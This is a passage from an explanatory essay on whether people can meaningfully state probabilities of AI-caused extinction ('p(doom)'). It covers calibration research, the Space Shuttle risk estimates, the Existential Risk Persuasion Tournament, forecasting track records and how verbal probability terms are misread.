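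He is right that a rational person can do without a single number. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of doom is between 5% and 60%. She will pay up to $5 for a ticket worth $100 if doom happens, and up to $40 for a ticket worth $100 if it doesn't. A bookmaker who sells her both tickets collects at most $45 and must pay out $100. She will sell the same tickets for no less than $60 and $95, so buying both costs him at least $155 for a $100 payout. He can't guarantee himself a profit either way, so the Dutch book argument doesn't show that anyone has to narrow a range to a single number.

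One person who responded to Christiano's figures gave doom 31%, a fine outcome 36%, and "???" the remaining 33%. If "???" could turn out either way, his p(doom) is anywhere from 31% to 64%. Giving that range is more honest than choosing the middle, and it is easily precise enough to show that he's worried. But he couldn't use it to decide on a policy that is worthwhile only if the risk is above 50%.

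Masrani uses decision theory as a loose guide when he plays poker, but makes important decisions by proposing and criticizing ideas. People who give a p(doom) can make decisions this way too. A commenter on LessWrong compared such a number to the last sentence of an essay, because it summarizes the thinking but isn't meant for further calculation. On that view, when someone says "30%", we should ask how she reached it before using the number in a calculation.

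### When the answer depends on what people do

Yudkowsky objected to p(doom) in a thread on X, which was online by December 2025 and is reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*. He wrote that he had spent two decades telling people to stop trading made-up dates for advanced AI at parties, and that they then started trading p(doom)s instead. His first objection was that people should want "action-conditional doom", the chance of disaster given a particular course of action.

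For example, suppose an expert thinks AI has a 40% chance of killing everyone if governments don't regulate it and a 5% chance if they do. She also thinks they are 60% likely to regulate it. Her p(doom) is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 40%, or 19%. A minister deciding whether to regulate AI needs the 40% and the 5%. The 19% is nearly useless to him, because it includes a guess about what he will decide.

Another commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay argued that even the 40% is hard to define. Astronomers can calculate the risk from an asteroid that nobody tries to deflect, because asteroids arrive without human help. But AI has to be built by people, and companies make their AI more controllable anyway because customers want products that do what they ask, so there's no obvious "no safety work" case to start from. People can avoid some of this problem by comparing two specific plans, as Alexander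 did when he estimated that a really good safety team with plenty of time and computing power would lower p(doom) by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team that its company treated as an afterthought.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that people may give the same number for different reasons. One person might say 30% because she thinks AI is easy to make safe but companies are reckless. Another might say 30% because he thinks AI is nearly impossible to make safe but governments will probably ban it. They would spend money differently, she on inspecting companies and he on getting the ban.

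He proposed asking people for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction. Commenters liked the focus on policy but found the question even harder to answer. One asked whose policy he meant, since the United Nations, a national regulator and the heads of twenty laboratories can do different things. Another asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 10%, 1% or zero. A third compared it to asking someone in 1920 for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France for fifty years. The objection about "prevent" is the most serious, because people can't tell whether a policy is sufficient until they have decided how much risk to accept. They would probably do best to name a policy and say how far they think it would lower the risk.

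### A badge of membership

Yudkowsky's last objection was that people use p(doom) as "some sort of weird astrological sign". Narayanan and Kapoor, who agree with him about little else, also thought that a high p(doom) had become a way for people in AI safety to show their commitment to the cause. A commenter on Yudkowsky's thread had seen people with high numbers tell others to ignore anyone with a low one, and people with low numbers do the reverse. Anyone who expects to be dismissed this way has a reason to give the number their friends approve of.

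People can also take the same p(doom) as a sign of belonging to different groups. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the figure was about a thousand times too high for a techno-optimist. Many people who consider 15% low for a p(doom) would refuse to board a plane with a 15% chance of crashing.

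Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, declined to give an interviewer his p(doom). He said he wasn't particularly confident in his answer, and that routinely asking people for such quick guesses makes the guesses seem more important than they are. His reason is about how people use the answer, so he could give a careful estimate where it would affect a decision without contradicting himself.

Yudkowsky's position is harder to defend. A commenter who works on preventing AI takeover didn't understand why he objected to the question when he held such a strong view himself, and thought it would be crazy to discuss the risk of takeover without giving an overall estimate. Yudkowsky denied that "Death with Dignity" had tried to give an absolute number. That's strictly true, but the essay describes a project that doubles humanity's chance of survival "from 0% to 0%", so readers can have little doubt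 about what his number would be.

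## How well people estimate rare and unprecedented events

In 2004 Yudkowsky wrote on the SL4 mailing list that invented probabilities "bear essentially no relation to reality". Psychologists had been testing that idea since the 1960s. They found that people's probability estimates are much too extreme, especially when people say they are nearly certain. But the estimates do contain some information, and people get better at making them when they practice with feedback. Extinction is a harder case because nobody can practice estimating it with feedback.

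### Intervals that miss the truth

In a typical experiment, students estimate how many eggs the United States produces in a year. Each student names one figure she is 99% sure is too low and another she is 99% sure is too high. The range between them is her 98% confidence interval. If she is well calibrated, the true value will fall outside about two of every hundred such intervals.

In the late 1960s, Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa at Harvard asked people for ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value of an unknown quantity. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, reported that the true value fell outside 426 of the 1,000 ranges, when good calibration would have given about 20 misses. Changing the wording barely helped. People who gave bounds they were 99.9% sure of missed 40% of the time, and people who gave "astonishingly low" and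 "astonishingly high" values missed 38% of the time.

These results agree with Yudkowsky's claim to SL4 that the truth falls outside 98% intervals 30% to 60% of the time, most often about 45%. But he left out the effect of training. Alpert and Raiffa scored a new group's answers, told the group about the earlier results and explained calibration at length. On a second set of questions, the group's misses fell from 34% to 19%. That is still far too many, but if one lesson can remove almost half of the misses, the numbers people give must have some relation to reality.

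In 1977, Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give on being right. The participants were reasonably well calibrated at odds up to 3 to 1. Above that, their odds rose much faster than their accuracy.

| Odds people gave on being right | How often they were right | Odds that would have matched |
|---|---|---|
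| 100 to 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 81% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 87% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 1,000,000 to 1 or more | 90% | 9 to 1 |

These results are very poor, since a person would be right half the time by guessing. Still, people who gave higher odds were right more often, so someone who knew about this study could translate "a million to one" into "nine to one". Yudkowsky suggested a similar translation in 2006, writing that when an expert says "a million to one" without good data or a precise model, the real odds are probably more like twenty to one. That rule seems sensible, but it only works if invented numbers carry some information.

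Experts also make poor estimates. In 1976, seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed. These misses are weaker evidence than seven misses on different embankments would be, because one surprise could make all the engineers wrong. Doctors were tested on many more cases when they examined 1,531 patients with coughs. When they were most confident that a patient had pneumonia, giving an average probability of 88%, fewer than 20% of those patients had it.

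People's intervals are also too narrow in real forecasts. Over about a decade, Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected financial executives' 80% confidence intervals for the coming year's stock-market return. Only 36% of the actual returns fell inside those intervals.

People are also overconfident about their own projects, which matters when asking a charity how likely it is to succeed. In a 1995 experiment, students named the dates by which they were 50% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, and only 45% by their 99% date. Yudkowsky admitted to a similar mistake. He had given a 90% chance that somebody would develop AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 as the most likely year, but by 2006 he considered this estimate "complete gibberish".

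### Harder questions

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people become more overconfident as questions get harder and are often underconfident on easy ones. If this pattern holds for questions as hard as forecasting superhuman AI, the odds people give on it should be among their worst.

Part of the pattern is a statistical artifact, though. Suppose a woman says she is 75% sure of every answer in a quiz, and gets 75% of them right. A psychologist then splits the questions into a harder half and an easier half, based on how many people answered each one correctly. The woman got 60% of the harder half right and 90% of the easier half, so she looks overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, when in fact she just can't tell which questions are hard.

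Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting raised a different objection in 1991. They suspected that psychologists were choosing questions with surprising answers. Most people would guess that murder is more common than suicide in the United States, because they hear about it more, and a quiz-writer is likely to pick that question because the guess is wrong. The three of them instead drew pairs of German cities at random and asked which city had more people. On average, people were 71% sure and were right 72% of the time. On ordinary general-knowledge questions, they were 67% sure and right only 53% of the time.

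People can be well calibrated about a familiar subject when nobody has selected the questions to trick them. For example, they judge a city's size by clues that usually work, such as whether it has a famous football team. It's unclear how far this applies to forecasts about superhuman AI, because nobody knows whether the clues people use there, such as how earlier technologies turned out, are reliable.

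Later researchers also found that people are far more overconfident when they produce an interval than when they judge how likely a given statement is, even if both tasks cover the same facts. This weakens Yudkowsky's use of the research in 2004, because he cited errors in 98% intervals to argue against Goertzel's "20%" and "1%", which were probabilities of a single event. The odds study is a closer match, but its worst errors came from people who were almost certain, so it is a much better argument against "99.99%" or "one in a million" than against "20%".

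By 2006 Yudkowsky was also warning that this calibration research was "dangerous knowledge", because people are tempted to use it only against their opponents. Someone who learns that experts are overconfident but forgets that she is too will find it easier to ignore evidence against her own views.

### Too high or too low

Overconfident people underestimate the chance of being surprised. That suggests they would underestimate rare disasters, but a famous experiment found the reverse.

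Lichtenstein and colleagues (1978) had people estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. People knew roughly which causes killed many and which killed few, but they greatly overestimated the rare ones and underestimated the common ones. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, which killed about 16 times as many, and wrongly thought homicide killed more people than diabetes. Barbara Combs and Slovic then counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely followed the coverage, with correlations of 0.85 and 0.89.

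Some of this is also a statistical artifact. If a disease kills five people a year, anyone who guesses badly will almost certainly guess too high, because there's very little room to guess too low. But people ranked homicide and diabetes in the wrong order because of news coverage, not because of this artifact.

Yudkowsky thought people might underestimate the chance of human extinction because it has never happened. He cited research suggesting that people who live on flood plains treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. But people have also seen the end of the world in dozens of films, and a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is.

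Extra detail has the same effect. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters about 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two countries would suspend relations. The second group gave significantly higher probabilities, even though its scenario was a special case of the first group's. A detailed story about how AI kills everyone, or about how governments will keep AI safe, can seem too likely in the same way.

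People also tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, there's a 52% chance that at least one does. People are therefore likely to be too optimistic about a project with many steps, like building a Friendly AI, and to underestimate the total risk of extinction, which has several possible causes. The experiments don't show a consistent bias in one direction for existential outcomes, so nobody can correct an estimate just by raising or lowering it.

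### The space shuttle

Yudkowsky's other example in 2004 was NASA's estimate of the chance that a space shuttle mission would fail, which he called "statistically laughable". After Challenger broke up in January 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman joined the commission that investigated the accident. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the lowest. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

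NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia, a rate of about 1 in 68. The chance of at least two losses was 39% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, as the engineers estimated, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000, as the managers estimated. Exactly two losses in 135 flights favor the engineers' figure over the managers' by a likelihood ratio of roughly 260,000 to 1.

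The engineers had an advantage, because Feynman spoke to them after the Challenger disaster. People who know the outcome tend to think it was more predictable than it was. In one experiment, 76% of people who learned only what a city had known beforehand thought a flood was too unlikely to need precautions. Among people who also knew that the flood had happened, 57% thought the city had been negligent. A third group was also warned to ignore the outcome, and 56% of them found the city negligent.

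NASA's managers stuck to their estimate of the shuttle's risk even after the Challenger disaster. Feynman asked three engineers and their manager to write down the chance that a flight would fail because of the shuttle's main engines. Two of the engineers wrote answers equivalent to about 1 in 200, and the third wrote 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it, but when Feynman pressed him, he said 1 in 100,000, far lower than any of the engineers' estimates.

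The most impressive estimate came before the disaster, from Louis Ullian, the officer responsible for public safety at the launch site. He found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, or about 1 in 24. After allowing for early mistakes and the extra care NASA would take, he put the shuttle's chance of failure at about 1 in 100. NASA answered that because the shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". The outside view was much better here than the inside view, even though no rocket like the shuttle had flown before.

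The shuttle case supports Yudkowsky's distrust of numbers without a foundation, but not a refusal to estimate. Ullian's number was close to the truth, though it was partly a count and partly a judgment about how much better the shuttle would be. A precise calculation isn't always safer than such an estimate. The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management had a model based on historical data that gave a negligible probability to the market conditions of 1998, in which the fund lost more than $500 million in a single day.

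### What practice and feedback can do

The best evidence that people can learn to state good probabilities comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In the 1980s, Tetlock noticed that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the Cold War was going (Harford 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He spent about two decades collecting some 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts. The experts barely beat random guessing and did worse than simple rules, such as predicting that recent trends would continue. About 15% of the events they had called impossible happened, and about a quarter of the events they had called certain didn't.

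Starting in 2011, Tetlock and his colleagues competed in a forecasting tournament funded by the US intelligence agencies. They recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast hundreds of questions, such as whether a particular leader would lose power by a certain date. About an hour of training in probability improved people's accuracy by roughly 10%. The best 2% each year became known as superforecasters, and most of them kept their lead the following year, which wouldn't have happened if they had just been lucky.

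Very few of these forecasters had a formula. They started from the record of similar cases, adjusted for the details by judgment and changed their numbers as news came in. So a probability that a practiced forecaster reaches by judgment can be very informative. But these forecasters had hundreds of chances to learn whether they had been right, usually within a year. Tetlock doubted that forecasts reaching many years ahead would be useful.

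Groups of forecasters also do well on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports on an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts from four platforms. Overall, events forecast at a given probability happened about that often, but in some of the most consequential areas the forecasts were systematically too high or too low.

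Accuracy also depends on how far away the event is. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) examines prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents implies a 70% chance. Prices far ahead of an event tend to be too close to 50%. In political markets, a 70-cent contract one week before the outcome has about an 83% chance of paying. Prices in sports markets are close to calibrated up to two days ahead, but much too close to 50% more than a month ahead. If the correction works the same way for unlikely results, a team priced at 10 cents that far ahead has only about a 2% chance of winning.

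This is the opposite of what Alpert and Raiffa found, and it suggests that a crowd's small probabilities for distant events may be several times too high. But the prices may reflect traders' incentives more than their judgment. A trader who thinks a 10-cent contract is worth 2 cents can make at most 10 cents by betting against it, and must tie up 90 cents until the event is settled.

AI systems have likely caught up with the best human forecasters on standard questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists 17 entries that rank above superforecasters on one part of the test. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, wrote that the next task was to learn how quickly this success fades on other kinds of questions, including conditional ones. For example, a forecaster might be very good at predicting who will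 win an election but bad at predicting how the result would affect the stock market. AI forecasters also have no past human extinctions to learn from, so a good record on other questions doesn't settle how far anyone should trust their estimates of extinction risk.

### A tournament about extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half specialists. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants first made their own forecasts on 59 questions. They then discussed their forecasts within their own group, and finally in mixed groups where each side could try to persuade the other.

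The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the main results. A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast, by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

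The two groups were furthest apart on AI, where the experts' estimate of the chance of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group persuaded the other much in four months of debate, despite being offered money for good arguments. If everyone had weighed the evidence impartially, their views should have converged. Karger and colleagues thought it more likely that people were looking for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, because nobody would soon find out they were wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

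Neither group is a fair sample. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and worry about AI is common in that movement. Half of the experts dropped out. Some participants complained that others had made little effort, and one recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible because anything that happens by 2030 has also happened by 2050.

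The organizers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of the chance of extinction. This is only weak evidence that the risk is low. A person might be good at predicting other people's opinions because she talks to many kinds of people, which would probably help her judgment too. But if most participants were wrong about AI, the people who best predicted their answers could easily be wrong too.

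The best evidence for Yudkowsky's original claim comes from a separate survey of the public. The median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5% when people answered with a percentage, and about 1 in 15 million when they answered with odds after seeing different examples. Because the answers changed by a factor of 750,000 with the form of the question, they provide almost no information about extinction. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected superforecasters and experts to be less easily swayed, but said that "forecasting low probabilities is very little studied".

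### How the forecasts have scored

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's shorter-range questions were known. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Three questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems, and another was about when an AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which happened in July 2025.

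| What AI achieved | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam covering many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Dividing the first probability by the second in each row and multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, so the evidence would favor the experts by 65 to 1 if the questions were independent. They aren't, because anyone who expected AI to improve slowly would get all four wrong for the same reason. Together, the four questions may provide only slightly stronger evidence than the Olympiad result alone, which favors the experts by a bit less than 4 to 1.

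The experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, but there their forecasts were less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. So the experts may have expected faster progress in general and happened to be right about AI. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

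Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. This shows a problem with using such scores to judge forecasts of disaster. Someone who always predicts that nothing unusual will happen gets an excellent score until something unusual does, and if that event is extinction, no forecaster will be alive to see the score fall.

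The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, though it still didn't beat extending the trend. Metaculus also found that the combined forecasts on its site did better than naive guesses about AI. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On one set of yes-or-no questions about AI, the site scored 0.207, only slightly better than guessing.

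In the newest review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When a leader said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18 months.

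Todd had made the same mistake. In August 2025 he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. The worst miss came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

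Todd thought he had gone wrong partly because progress had sped up in 2024 and he didn't know whether it would last. His forecasts often fell between the slower and faster trends, but AI stayed on the faster one. He and most other forecasters were right, though, that AI wouldn't have large effects on economic output or employment by now.

Forecasts of AI progress can also be too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has AI going from fully automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace it described, and by July they had raised their estimate to about 75%. That is a very good result for such an aggressive scenario, but these reviews cover a short period in which almost every measure of AI rose together. Someone who had forecast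 rapid progress every year since 1999, as people at the Singularity Institute did, would have been wrong for most of that time.

These scores show how fast AI improved, but they don't directly measure the chance of survival. A person can expect very fast progress and still think AI will be safe. In the tournament, people's accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with how likely they thought extinction was.

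The scores matter indirectly, because extinction by AI before 2100 is less likely if powerful AI arrives late. In a follow-up question, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.225%, but at about 1% if human-level AI arrived by 2070. So a superforecaster who now accepts that AI is coming much sooner should, by her own reasoning, raise her estimate to about 1%. That is still only a third of the experts' 3%, so the groups also disagreed about how dangerous the AI would be once it existed.

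### Why survival is weak evidence

Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction this century at 10% and another puts it at 1%. The first therefore gives survival a 90% chance and the second gives it 99%. If humanity survives, the result favors the second person's estimate by only 0.99/0.90, or 1.1 to 1. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible should then be about 52% confident that the second was right.

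Humanity would have to survive 32 independent dangers, with the two people disagreeing in the same way about each, for the evidence to favor the second person by 20 to 1, because 1.1 to the 32nd power is just over 20. With the tournament's figures of 3% and 0.38% for AI, it would take 113 dangers. Checking every year instead of waiting until 2100 wouldn't strengthen the evidence, because each year of survival would favor the second person by about 1.001 to 1, which compounds to only about 1.1 to 1 over a hundred years.

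Survival is much stronger evidence against somebody who was nearly certain of doom. If one person puts the chance of doom at 99% and another at 10%, survival favors the second by 90 to 1. So if somebody builds a superhuman AI, events could refute the claim that it will almost certainly kill everyone, but they couldn't refute an estimate of 10%.

Even ordinary long-range forecasts are hard to score fairly before their deadlines. Suppose a site asks whether each of a hundred surprising events will happen by 2100. In 2030, the only questions with answers will be those where the event has already happened, so scoring just those questions would make surprising events look certain. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this effect in 435,259 forecasts from Metaculus. Only 35 of the 2,018 events had resolved ahead of schedule, but including them raised the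 apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. That difference would matter little for a forecast of 50%, but it is larger than the superforecasters' entire estimate of the chance of extinction.

People sometimes try to avoid forecasts altogether and work from the fact that a disaster has never happened. Statisticians have a simple formula for this, called the rule of three. If an event has a probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials, the chance that it never happens is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately:

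*p* = 3/*n*

If something hasn't happened in 300 trials, the rule of three lets us be about 95% confident, in the statistician's sense, that its probability per trial is below 3/300, or 1%. This is an upper limit, not a best guess. The space shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster, and by the same rule that record was consistent with any risk up to about 1 in 8. NASA would have needed 300,000 safe flights to support its managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 from the record alone.

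The rule can give a useful estimate for natural disasters. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 300,000 years, or 3,000 centuries, so the chance of extinction from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes is probably below 0.1% per century. This estimate may be a little too low, since only members of a surviving species can make it. It also doesn't cover the risk from AI, which has existed only in the last of those centuries.

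For superhuman AI, *n* is zero, so the rule gives no limit. Somebody could instead count earlier inventions as trials. If 3,000 important inventions have not wiped out humanity, the risk from the next one should be below 1 in 1,000. That works for an invention chosen at random, but people worry about superhuman AI because they think it is unlike the other 3,000. NASA's managers also thought the shuttle was too different from earlier rockets for their record to apply, and they were wrong. But Ullian could count actual failures of those rockets, and the shuttle was also a rocket.

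## What is gained and lost by withholding a number

Someone who doubts her own estimate of an existential outcome can withhold it. But she will usually still call the danger "serious" or "unlikely", and her listeners will supply their own numbers. Intelligence analysts and psychologists have measured how much such numbers differ.

### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951, a US intelligence report concluded that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Sherman Kent, one of the people responsible for the report, what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalled answering 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the sentence,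 and their estimates ranged from 20% to 80%. They had agreed on the wording without noticing that they disagreed about whether an attack was likely.

Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers about 41 expressions of likelihood. The analysts agreed closely on some, such as "probably", for which 90% gave a figure within ten points of 75%. For "serious possibility", only about half came within ten points of the most common answer, and most answers lay between 25% and 95%. The analysts also disagreed on "could", "might" and "possibly", which are the words people tend to use about AI and extinction. Policy officers gave consistently lower figures than analysts did, so the officials who had to act on a warning tended to think the danger less likely than the analysts meant.

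The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, tried to solve this problem by defining its terms. "Very likely" means a probability above 90%, and "very unlikely" means one below 10%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, showed 223 volunteers sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. A quarter of them put "very likely" below 70%. Among readers who saw only words, the median estimate for "very unlikely" was 33%, though about half of them could look up the official definitions. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase lowered that median to 17% and cut the share of misreadings across all the phrases from 53% to 41%.

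*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger survey, with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people took the IPCC's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested the official wording of US intelligence reports on 924 people. On average, the ranges people gave overlapped with the intended ones by 32% when they saw only words, and by 66% when numbers followed in brackets. A link to a table of definitions helped much less, probably because few readers open one.

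This drift toward 50% matters most for small probabilities. A researcher who privately puts the chance of extinction at 1% might write "very unlikely" instead of the number to avoid alarming anyone. If her readers are like Budescu's, many will think she means about 33%.

People may also use words differently when the outcome is terrible. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took "likely" to mean 50% or less. One thought "triggering is likely" meant that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. A 10% chance of an avalanche may feel high. Similarly, someone who calls a disaster from AI "likely" might mean 10% or 90%.

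All these experiments test whether listeners understand the number a speaker has in mind, not whether the speaker has good grounds for it. If a researcher has no basis for her 20%, saying "20%" conveys her estimate more accurately but doesn't make it any better founded.

### How listeners react to a number

People who hear a number tend to stay close to it when they make their own estimate, even when they know it is irrelevant. This effect is called anchoring. In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked for their best guess. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

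A famous researcher's p(doom) could easily have the same effect, and people would have more reason to take it seriously than a number from a wheel. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey showed that the public's estimates of extinction risk shift easily.

Wintle and colleagues checked for anchoring on a smaller scale. After their main experiment, they asked people what each phrase meant to them personally. Those who could see the official ranges gave much the same answers as those who couldn't. People may be easier to anchor on whether AI will end the world, because few have a settled view on that, whereas most have a settled sense of what "unlikely" means. Forecasters can reduce anchoring by writing down their own estimates before they hear anyone else's, as participants in the 2022 extinction tournament did.

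Researchers also worry that admitting uncertainty will reduce the public's trust in them. van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this with 1,122 people, who read an estimate of UK unemployment, India's tiger population or global warming. Some saw only the estimate, some saw it with a range, and others saw it with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower". Average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone and 4.31 with the range, a difference small enough to be due to chance. It fell to 3.51 with the vague statement.

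Those estimates were about the present or the past, and people might react differently to forecasts. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) first surveyed 10,519 people in 12 countries about a current COVID-19 statistic, and then 2,309 people in the UK about current or projected deaths. Giving a range lowered trust in the number slightly or not at all, and had little effect on trust in its source, even for projections. Saying that a number was uncertain without saying by how much could lower both kinds of trust. But an earlier study had found that giving a range for future COVID-19 deaths reduced trust in scientists.

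This suggests that someone who gives a p(doom) of "between 5% and 60%" would lose less trust than someone who says "20%, but nobody really knows". The comparison is imperfect because the ranges in these experiments came from data, while a p(doom) range would come from personal judgment. Readers may also overlook how wide the range is. In a second experiment by van der Bles and colleagues, halving or doubling the range around the unemployment figure had no clear effect on how uncertain people thought the figure was.

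Numbers also get separated from their caveats. A headline can quote a p(doom) without the qualifications that came with it. Kent's office once had to produce tables of how another country might divide nuclear material it didn't yet have among weapons that didn't yet exist. The analysts worried that someone would detach the tables from the written warnings, so they printed a warning in red across the tables themselves.

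### When a decision depends on the number

Suppose a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as the burden of a precaution against it. The precaution is worth taking if it lowers the probability of disaster by more than 1/1,000, or 0.1 percentage points. If it removes the whole risk, people who put that risk at 1% and at 50% should both take it, so they don't need to settle their disagreement first. They do need to settle it if the precaution is very burdensome or removes only a little of the risk.

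| Precaution | Benefit if the risk is 1% | Benefit if the risk is 50% | Does the dispute matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 1, removes all the risk | 10 | 500 | No, take it |
| Costs 100, removes all the risk | 10 | 500 | Yes |
| Costs 1, removes a hundredth of the risk | 0.1 | 5 | Yes |

Many real precautions are like the first row. Airline pilots plan for an engine failure before every takeoff, though the chance of one on a typical flight is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. The plan takes a few minutes, so nobody has to settle which figure is right. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* similarly argues that people should give superintelligence at least a 1% chance of arriving within five years. That figure is high enough for the paper's intended readers, who don't think AI safety is worth discussing at all. A long worldwide pause in AI development is more like the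 second row, because it would delay new medicines along with the danger.

The number can also matter when someone chooses between two cheap precautions. Suppose one cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe by a tenth, and the other, at the same price, cuts the risk of an equally bad pandemic by half a percentage point. The first precaution lowers the AI risk by 0.1 percentage points if that risk is 1%, and by 5 percentage points if it is 50%. A donor who can afford only one should choose the AI precaution if she thinks the AI risk is above 5%.

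Comparing two precautions against AI often doesn't require an estimate of the risk, because a program that removes a fifth of the risk is twice as good as one that removes a tenth, whether the risk is 1% or 50%.

### Ranges and conditions

Kent suggested that analysts describe dangers whose odds nobody can estimate as "possible", without a modifier, to tell readers to make plans without implying any odds. In Wark's survey, most answers for "possibly" lay between 10% and 80%, which suggests that readers infer odds anyway. A few of those readers may have meant what Kent did, because when somebody marked most of the scale, Wark recorded its midpoint.

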